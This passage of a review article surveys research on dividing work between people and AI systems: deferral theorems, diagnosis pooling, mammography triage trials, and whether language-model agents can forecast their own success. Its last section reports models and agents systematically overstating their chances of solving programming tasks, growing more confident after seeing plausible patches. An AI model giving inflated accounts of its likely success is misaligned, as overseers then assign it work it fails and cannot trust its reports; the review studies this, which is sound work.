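The general proof works the same way. It starts with a rule that sometimes goes against each party. For each party, Peng and colleagues take a combination of probabilities where the rule goes against that party and use it to construct a set of cases on which the rule does worse than that party and no better than any other party. When these sets are merged, the rule does worse than every party.

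This problem arises because calibration describes each party's ratings separately. Of the 30 claims the AI rates at 90%, 90% are valid, but none of those that the handler rates at 40% are. Only complete certainty avoids the problem, because if every claim a party rates at 100% is valid, those claims are valid whatever rating the other party gives.

This leaves one safe arrangement, in which one party makes every decision and the other overrules it only to correct obvious errors it is certain about. A handler who has seen that the policy expired before the storm could safely overrule the AI, but one who is only 95% sure could not. Even this arrangement is safe only if the handler is right every time they feel certain, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

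The theorem does not apply to learning to defer, which uses past cases that record both parties' answers and the truth. In the example, the insurer would learn from such records that a claim is always invalid when one party says 90% and the other says 40%. It could then follow the more doubtful party on those claims and the certain party on the rest, and would make no errors. Independent errors would also help, as they do in a jury that votes by majority, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI that read the same documents will err independently.

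The theorem is about the worst case, so following the more confident party may still work well on most real tasks, but the insurer can't know that without checking past cases. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts scored by squared error, where averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

### Shared errors

Averaging two forecasts cancels their errors if one is too high and the other too low, but not if both are too high by the same amount. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can be sure of benefiting from it. They prove that a benefit is guaranteed if the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated and the AI's forecasts have at least some known minimum relationship to the truth. The person can then adjust their forecast slightly towards the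 new information in the AI's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person.

The correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder first corrected the human forecasts for systematic bias, then added GPT-5's forecasts using their cautious method. This made no measurable difference on ForecastBench and reduced the squared error on the survey experiments by about 3%.

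They also tried prompts that told the model to reason differently from people or to correct people's likely errors. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 attempts, when a prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments. That prompt made GPT-5 less accurate on its own but reduced the combined forecast's squared error by about 6%. So the AI that works best alone may not be the one that works best with a person. An employer choosing between two models should test each with its staff.

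### Shared information

Errors often overlap because the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, and a person who forgets this will count that evidence twice. Say a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease. A test result that is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it raises the chance to 50%. An AI that has seen the same result also estimates 50%. If the doctor treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, they count the test result twice and their own estimate rises to 80%.

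Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when people make this mistake. The result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- If there is little overlap, the AI's advice helps even a person who double-counts.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a stronger one improves them.
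- With high overlap, advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

This is a mathematical model and not an experiment, but it does explain how accurate advice can do harm.

Routing avoids double-counting because only one party decides each case. But the system has to identify where each party is better. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that this becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more fine-grained, and may be impossible when the person uses information that the system can't observe.

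For example, suppose a handler can get a police report on half of all theft claims. They are right on all of those and on 60% of the others, for an average of 80%. The AI is right on 85% of both kinds. If the system can't tell which claims have a report, it does best by leaving them all to the AI and getting 85% right. Giving the handler only the claims with a report would raise accuracy to 92.5%. The handler is worth consulting because they have information the system lacks, but the system would need that same information to know when to consult them.

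Merging the person's and the AI's answers also loses information. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the usual methods preserve the AI's calibration but not the person's, because the person supplies a single answer rather than a probability. A handler gives the same answer, "valid", whether they are 55% or 99% sure.

### Pooling answers instead of assigning cases

The clearest success comes from a study in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same cases instead of dividing them. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written medical cases. The researchers gave these cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

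To pool the answers, the researchers translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis earned one point if it was first on a list, half a point if it was second, a third if it was third, and so on. They multiplied the points by a weight based on how accurate the physicians, or the particular model, had been on other cases, then ranked the diagnoses by total score.

The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians. Yet adding one physician to any single model improved its results, and adding more physicians improved them further. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed, so the errors overlapped but left room for a gain.

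Pooling rankings can put a diagnosis first that nobody ranked first, which assigning the case to one person or model can't do. For example, a physician and two models with equal weights might each rank a different diagnosis first and pulmonary embolism second. If first place earns 1 point and second place earns half a point, pulmonary embolism comes first with 1.5 points, and each of the other three diagnoses gets 1.

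Pooling diagnoses is helped by there being tens of thousands of possible ones. Two parties who are both wrong will often name different diseases, so their wrong answers don't add up the way right answers do. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the gain from pooling may be much smaller.

Pooling also takes more of people's time. A physician has to diagnose every case, whereas a system that defers can leave most cases to the AI. As a compromise, Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another expert only if the first physician and the models disagree or the physician is unsure.

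The gains would probably be smaller in practice. An editorial board selected the cases partly for their educational value, and the physicians found them unusually hard. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a model. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and a better model leaves fewer errors for a physician to correct.

### As AI overtakes people

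The table below keeps the person at 70% and assumes independent errors on yes-or-no questions, while the AI improves.

| AI alone | Oracle assignment | Share of disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 37% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 11% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the possible gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to 0.7. The gain also becomes much harder to achieve, because at 99% the person is right in only about one of every 43 disagreements. Still, perfect assignment would remove 70% of the AI's errors in every row. If those errors are very serious, looking for them could be worthwhile even at 99%.

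In medical diagnosis, a clinician working with an AI may already do no better than the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found that their average diagnostic accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the pairs wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that adding clinicians reduced the AI's accuracy, but it gives no sign that adding them improved it.

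In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants with help from a language model made better stock decisions than participants who used only a conventional optimisation algorithm, and better ones than full automation. But an average gain like this can arise even if no one does better with the AI than the better of the two would alone. Suppose an AI scores 80, one manager scores 90 alone and another scores 60. If the strong manager ignores the AI and the weak one copies it, they score 90 and 80, an average of 85, which beats both the AI and the managers' original average of 75. The paper therefore derives a minimum for the share of people who do better with the AI than either would alone.

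In Amin and colleagues' model, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, full automation eventually becomes the best option at every level of overlap. That conclusion depends on what the person knows and the AI doesn't. A claims handler who can phone the customer may stay useful long after the AI judges claims better. But it may then be best for the handler to tell the AI what the customer said and let it decide.

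## Should the person or the machine do the assigning?

Assigning a case well requires estimating whether the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. A claims handler who chooses which claims to keep relies on a sense of their own ability, while software relies on the AI's confidence scores and on past results. In the main experiments that compare the two, software has assigned cases better than people. The best argument for letting people do it is that they often have information about a case that the software lacks.

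### One hundred photographs, assigned both ways

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared both arrangements on the same task. They asked people on a crowd-work site to choose the right category from ten options for each of 100 ImageNet photographs of everyday objects and animals, and paid them five cents per right answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s.

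One group worked alone, and another had an extra button that handed the photograph to the AI. People in the second group knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned the five cents whenever the AI was right. In the reverse arrangement, the AI handed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Photographs right |
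|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Oracle assignment | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate to the AI raised their accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance, and they would have done better by handing over every photograph. When the AI could delegate to people, it gained 10 of the 12.9 points that perfect assignment would have added to its score. It gained even from weak partners, since only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

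However, the reverse arrangement was only simulated. The 146 people classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers afterwards used the AI's answer where its confidence was high enough and the person's answer elsewhere. People might do better or worse if they saw only the difficult photographs. The classifier is also old, and a current one would probably gain less from delegating.

The rule worked partly because the classifier's average confidence, 76.9%, almost matched its accuracy, 77%. AI models' confidence isn't always so accurate. But the rule still worked when Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. A new group of people working alone classified 48% of these photographs correctly. An AI that delegated whenever its confidence was below 50% would have reached about 63%. The researchers found that cut-off by trying many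 on the same data, but every cut-off below 95% did better than the AI or the people alone.

### Why a good rule helped people so little

A person who knew exactly which photographs they would get wrong could match the oracle without knowing anything about the AI. They would keep the ones they would get right and hand the rest to the AI, which can't lower the score because they would have gotten those wrong anyway.

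The people in the experiment were far from this. According to Fügener and colleagues' fitted trend, they handed over about 2% of the photographs that everyone could classify and about 18% of those that 70% of people could classify. The rate stopped rising for harder photographs, and people handed over only about 17% of those that 10% of people could classify.

The earlier participants may not have known a good rule for delegating, or they may have been reluctant to use the AI. To find out, the researchers asked 453 new people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate any photograph they rated below 4 to the AI. For another group, software delegated those photographs automatically.

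| Group | Photographs delegated | Photographs right |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Advice more than doubled the delegation rate, so reluctance to use the AI was not the main problem. Yet neither advice nor automatic delegation did significantly better than the AI's 77%. Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge, meaning that people misjudged their own ability. For photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, people's average certainty was almost the same however hard the photograph was.

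People's certainty did partly predict whether they were right. In the group without advice, people were right on 43% of the photographs they kept with a certainty of 1, and on 87% of those they kept with a certainty of 4. Another part of the explanation may be that the photographs people found hard were hard for the AI too. If the people in the automatic group were also right on 87% of what they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of what it received, well below its average of 77%. The AI's true figure may be higher, because some people in that group seem to have overstated their certainty, perhaps to keep the photograph.

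Feedback didn't help either. In a later experiment, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every photograph. They got 54.4% right, compared with 53.4% for people without feedback, and the two groups delegated about equally often. The experiment was a single session of 100 photographs, so it is weak evidence about what months of practice would do. It also took place in 2021, when workers on the site seem to have been answering more carelessly than before.

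### How accurate are people who can see the AI's assessment?

In many workplaces, a person sees the AI's assessment and decides whether to follow it, in effect assigning each case to the AI or to themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how well people do this and used the results to design a better division of work.

Their participants judged whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true or false. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its assessments, so 80% of statements assessed at $x = 0.8$ are true.

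They define $V(x)$ as the probability that a person who sees the assessment $x$ classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability $x$ when it answers "true" and $1-x$ when it answers "false". The highest accuracy available for a statement with assessment $x$ is therefore

$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\,x,\,1-x\}.$$

The person should make the decision when $V(x)$ is the largest of the three, and the AI should make it otherwise. A person who made the best use of the AI's assessment would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. So if $V(x)$ is lower than the AI's accuracy, people are overruling the AI when they shouldn't.

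In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the web, and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always copying the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements.

| AI's assessment that the statement is true | AI right if it decides | Person right if they decide |
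|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its assessment was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The best design therefore lets the AI judge the statements it is confident about and gives people the rest.

### Predicting a division of work before trying it

Agarwal and colleagues used $V(x)$ to predict how other designs would perform. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, however the designer arrived at it. For example, if the system hides its assessments but tells people that 57% of the statements they receive are true, their accuracy should be $V(0.57)$, or 64%. If the assumption holds, one experiment is enough to compare a very large number of designs.

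The second stage tested five designs on 2,000 other people, who judged 40 statements each. Four of them are in this table.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's assessment? | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.8% | 74.7% |
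| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points. The largest miss was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points over letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and by 1.6 points over letting the AI decide everything. Showing people its assessment of the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. An assessment near 50% gives people little information, and $V(x)$ is almost flat in that range. The best possible computer combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's assessments would have reached 75.3% accuracy, so more elaborate teamwork could have added little in this task.

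This is stronger evidence for assignment by software than the photograph experiment is, because people actually received only the uncertain statements. The researchers used the AI's calibrated assessments to calculate accuracy on the automated statements.

The gain over full automation took a lot of human time. In the best design, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero. Over 100 statements, that is about 33 minutes of work for 1.6 more right answers, or roughly 21 minutes per additional right answer. An encyclopedia publisher might find that worthwhile, but a social network with millions of posts a day probably wouldn't.

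People could look things up and GPT-4o couldn't, which was probably a large part of their advantage. An AI that can search the web would probably be confident and right about many more statements, and might leave people a much narrower range or none. Employers shouldn't apply the limits of 0.33 and 0.69 to other systems, but they could use the same method to find limits for those systems.

The experiment also shows a problem with training a deferral system on answers that people gave without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues looked at statements the AI rated as probably false, with an average assessment of 24%. People who saw no assessment got 61% of them right, while people who saw that average got 73% right. A system trained on the unaided answers would therefore underestimate how well people do once it shows them the AI's assessment.

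### Overconfident amateurs and sceptical radiologists

People who overrule a good AI may be trusting their own evidence too much or the AI's too little. The fact-checkers were clearly overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people give each source. Let $s$ be the probability that a statement is true according to the person's own evidence alone, and $p$ the person's final estimate. A simple model is

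$$\operatorname{logit} p = b\,\operatorname{logit} x + c\,\operatorname{logit} s,\qquad \operatorname{logit} p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the two sources are independent and the statement was equally likely to be true or false to begin with, the right weights are $b = c = 1$. The fact-checkers' weights were about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence.

Agarwal, Moehring and two other co-authors had earlier run an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87, which is close to correct, but gave the AI's assessment a weight of only 0.26. In some cases they were more accurate when they did not see the AI's assessment.

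Suppose the AI puts the probability of "yes" at 80% and the person's own evidence puts it at 30%. The correct combined estimate is 63%, but the fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' weights give 41%, so both groups would wrongly answer "no". To correct this, the fact-checkers would have to learn how often they are wrong, while the radiologists would need evidence that the AI is often right.

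Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are open to advice. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on two studies of very different tasks. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Telling such people to trust the AI more may therefore do little, whereas letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high avoids the problem.

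### Triage of 100,000 mammograms

The large field test of assignment by software is MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

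*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7% of the mammograms scored 10 and that the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The largest possible reduction was 50%, because every mammogram still needed at least one reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial tested non-inferiority, which means it checked whether the rate with AI support could be more than 20% higher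 than the rate without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the top of that interval was below 1.20.

In the breast cancer screening trial, screening with AI support needed little more than half the readings and was probably not much worse than screening without it, if it was worse at all. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 cases with AI support compared with 93 without, could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the difference of 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

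AI-supported screening also found 76 more cancers (338 compared with 262), with almost the same number of false alarms, but only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of early, non-invasive cancer, which is some evidence that the extra cancers mattered.

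Triage is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, because replacing two readers with one should, by itself, reduce the number found. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists could see the risk scores. They were told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of triage. To do that, a trial would have to use the scores to assign readers and hide both the scores and the marks from them.

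In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists, compared with 29% higher in MASAI. The review advises against pooling such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

MASAI tested a mild form of assignment by software. The AI decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, but never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. The radiologists rejected many of its warnings, and recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk. They could also refer any difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, and did so about as often with AI support (3.8% of cases) as without it (3.7%).

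One weakness of triage by risk score is that the second radiologist sees only the mammograms that the AI has scored as high-risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial model on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But each gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these missed cancers would have gone to a single reader with either version, so the newer one was no better at directing a second reader to them.

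### Information that only the person has

The theft claims in the previous section show when people should do the assigning. Software that couldn't tell which claims had a police report did best by leaving them all to the AI, which reached 85%. The handler can tell, so if the handler does the assigning and keeps only the claims with a report, the handler and the AI together can reach 92.5%.

The handler doesn't have to do this perfectly. Suppose they also keep 40% of the claims that have no report, out of misplaced confidence, and get only 60% of those right. The pair still gets 87.5% of all claims right. Leaving everything to the AI becomes better only when the handler keeps more than 60% of the claims that have no report.

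Letting people assign cases seems most promising when they have a concrete reason for keeping one, such as a document or a phone call that the AI has no access to. A claims handler can check whether a police report exists, but must judge whether a blurry photograph is too hard for them, and the people in Fügener and colleagues' experiments judged this badly. An insurer could let software assign every claim by default and allow the handler to take one back by recording a concrete reason. The insurer could later use these records to check whether the handler had been right.

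People may also assign cases better if they have the right information about the task and the AI. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to predict other people's incomes or delegate each prediction to an AI. Some participants could see how income varied with a characteristic such as occupation, some could see how accurate the AI was for people with that characteristic, and others could see both or neither.

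Only people with both kinds of information did significantly better than those with neither. Information about incomes alone made people delegate less, and information about the AI alone made them delegate more. This fits the cost formula, in which the choice depends on the difference between the person's accuracy and the AI's. Information about only one of them can make that one more attractive without showing whether it is better than the other.

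Context can also be more useful to the person than the AI's prediction. Spitzer and colleagues cite the radiology experiment, in which radiologists made better diagnoses when given contextual information but not when given the AI's predictions. That is a reason to give people more information about the case before adding another prediction, though this finding is about diagnosis rather than delegation.

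### Designing an AI for the cases it will receive

If people choose what to delegate, the most accurate AI overall may not be the best one to give them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice. In one example, users of a flight-booking agent always book business trips themselves because the agent doesn't know their employer's rules. The developer should then train the agent only on personal trips, even if that makes it worse at booking business trips.

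In their model, the person and the AI each see only some of the facts, so neither can distinguish cases that differ only in facts it doesn't see. The example below uses their numbers with invented labels. A shopping agent has to decide the highest price worth paying. The user knows what kind of item it is, and the agent knows the state of the market. The table gives the right price for each of the 16 equally likely combinations.

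| Item | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Toys | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Tickets | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Clothes | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a wrong price is the square of the error. An agent built for all four kinds of item does best by choosing the average of each column, which gives 14, 12, 40 and 10. The user always gets tickets right by paying 40, so they keep those and delegate the rest. The average penalty for the pair is then 54.5.

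But the agent never has to buy tickets. If the developer leaves them out, the column averages become 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, which are much closer to the right prices for books, toys and clothes. The average penalty for the pair falls to 5.3, about a tenth of what it was. If each agent bought everything by itself, though, the specialised agent would have an average penalty of 268 and the general one 202. The general agent would therefore score better on a benchmark that covers all purchases, even though it is much worse for this user.

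Greenwood and colleagues assume that users know, perhaps from experience, which party does better on each kind of case. The photograph experiments give some reason to doubt this, although it is easier to recognise a ticket purchase than a photograph one will get wrong. Delegating the wrong cases would also be worse with a specialised agent. If the user delegated tickets by accident, the average penalty for those purchases would be 1,049, compared with 590 for the general agent.

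Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method always finds it. Even a developer who knows everything about the task may therefore be unable to work it out. A practical alternative is to release an agent, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those and repeat. They show that this process settles on a design that may not be the best possible, but it often performed quite well in their simulations.

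With real users, retraining could also reinforce their mistakes. If people avoid delegating a kind of case that the AI handles well, the developer will leave those cases out of the next round of training. The AI may then get worse at them, until people are right to avoid delegating them.

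## Can AI models tell in advance which tasks they will fail?

Software can have an AI judge every mammogram or insurance claim before deciding who handles it, because one more judgement costs almost nothing. But by the time an agent has finished a three-hour programming job and can say how confident it is in the result, it has already spent the money and may have changed files or sent messages. To assign such a job well, someone has to estimate the agent's chance of success before it starts.

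An AI model can estimate its chance of failing a task before, during or after the attempt. An estimate made before can determine whether the model or a person gets the task, one made during can determine whether the model should stop and hand the task over, and one made after can determine whether a person should check the result. Most confidence scores in selective prediction are made after the attempt, when the model has already produced an answer.

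Research on estimates made before an attempt largely starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced P(IK), "the probability that I know", to test whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to P(IS), the probability that an agent succeeds at a task with many steps. Naming the capital of France takes recall, whereas fixing a bug also depends on things the agent hasn't seen yet, such as how the rest of the code works.

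### Forecasts on 1,140 programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model to estimate, without solving the task, the percentage chance that it would succeed in one attempt, and warned that accepting a task and then failing would be a very serious mistake. They then had the models do the tasks and compared the results with the estimates.

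Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, though most Claude models still distinguished them less well than several Llama and GPT models.

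Some of these models normally write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Barkan and colleagues switched this off because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its reasoning before forecasting whether it would succeed. The test therefore isolates a model's first impression, but a manager could let a model study a task for a minute before asking for a forecast.

It isn't clear that people would do better. Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison, but they cite an experiment with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which language models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people or better. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a wide range of tests. The best model narrowly beat the people overall, but most models fell well short of them in metacognition and self-awareness. However, the models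 were asked about the limits of their knowledge after they had answered, so that question tested hindsight rather than forecasting.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its code passed every test and lost a dollar otherwise, while declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. It could see all its earlier contracts, but it learned the results of only those it had accepted.

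The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models. They used 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible ordering of solvable and unsolvable tasks. This made half of all contracts solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

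GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But it was no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and its average estimate of its own success had fallen only somewhat. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, though they became only slightly better at making this distinction.

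To see how this can happen, let $a$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $b$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

An imaginary model accepts any contract it rates above 65%. At first it gives 90% to six in ten solvable contracts and four in ten unsolvable ones, and 70% to all the others. It accepts everything, so $a=b=1$ and it earns nothing. After a few failures it lowers every estimate by 10 points. Its ranking is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.60, and its average estimate, now 70%, is still above the true rate of 50%. But the model now accepts only the contracts it rates at 80%, and earns (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 10 cents per contract. It earns more because the lower estimates put half the contracts below the cut-off, and even its weak ranking places more of the unsolvable contracts in that half.

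Barkan and colleagues found that the real models' decisions were consistent with a cut-off of this kind almost all the time. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the models' estimates, and the estimates were what was wrong. The cut-offs were also higher than 50%, which is where a decision-maker who cares only about average profit would put them. If $u(w)$ is the value that a model places on having won $w$ dollars so far, and $p_T$ is its cut-off, then it is indifferent at the cut-off:

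$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, a cut-off of 65% at $w=0$ implies $u(-1)\approx-1.9$, so losing a dollar matters almost twice as much as gaining one. All the models showed this pattern, which economists call risk aversion.

In the imaginary example, risk aversion partly offsets overconfidence. A model with a cut-off of 50% would have kept accepting every contract. But if a developer corrected the estimates and left the cut-off at 65%, the model would decline even the better half of the contracts, which have a true success rate of 60%, and would again earn nothing. A developer who improves a model's calibration should therefore check its decisions as well as its forecasts.

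The models may be less risk-averse than they appear, because Barkan and colleagues calculated risk aversion from the models' stated estimates. A model that gives a 70% chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50% would look risk-averse even if it weren't. The prompt also told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, and to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior under the same instructions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation, but models may learn less from failure in ordinary use, without such instructions.

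### Before the attempt and after it

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models. One agent attempted each of 100 programming problems that typically require changes to several files, and another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the existing code but couldn't run or change it. After the attempt, it could also see the changes the first agent proposed.

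| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

How much this overconfidence matters depends on the cost of a failure. With the earlier example costs of 5 for asking a person who is always right and 20 for an uncaught error, the threshold is 75%. Gemini 3 Pro would keep nearly every task, at an expected cost of 0.78 × 20 = 15.6 per task instead of 5. But if failures are obvious, the threshold can be as low as the 11% calculated earlier for a three-hour programming task, and the agent should try these tasks whether its real chance of success is 22% or 99%.

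Treating Gemini's 99% estimate as 22% would correct the average, but it wouldn't show which tasks to hand over, because Gemini gave almost every task the same estimate. The other two models ranked tasks somewhat better, but their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 are a weak basis for assigning expensive work.

All three models distinguished successes from failures better before the attempt than after it, even though they had more information afterward. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If timing made no difference, all three models would still do better before the attempt about one time in eight.

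Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because it might not find the exact name the underlying software uses for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence for every model. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so the search added no information about which patches worked. Correcting the estimates with past results would have been cheaper and more accurate. The other two models' confidence fell more on the bad patches, as it should in a useful review, but this could be chance. Reviewing a patch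 cost 52 cents with the bug search, compared with 23 cents without it.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Forecasts during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether AI agents get better at predicting their own success as they work on a task. They used ten models and 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs and requests from real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem.

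All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, which at first made them better at telling those problems from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the problems they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Some of them recovered when the researchers asked for one more estimate after the work was finished. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

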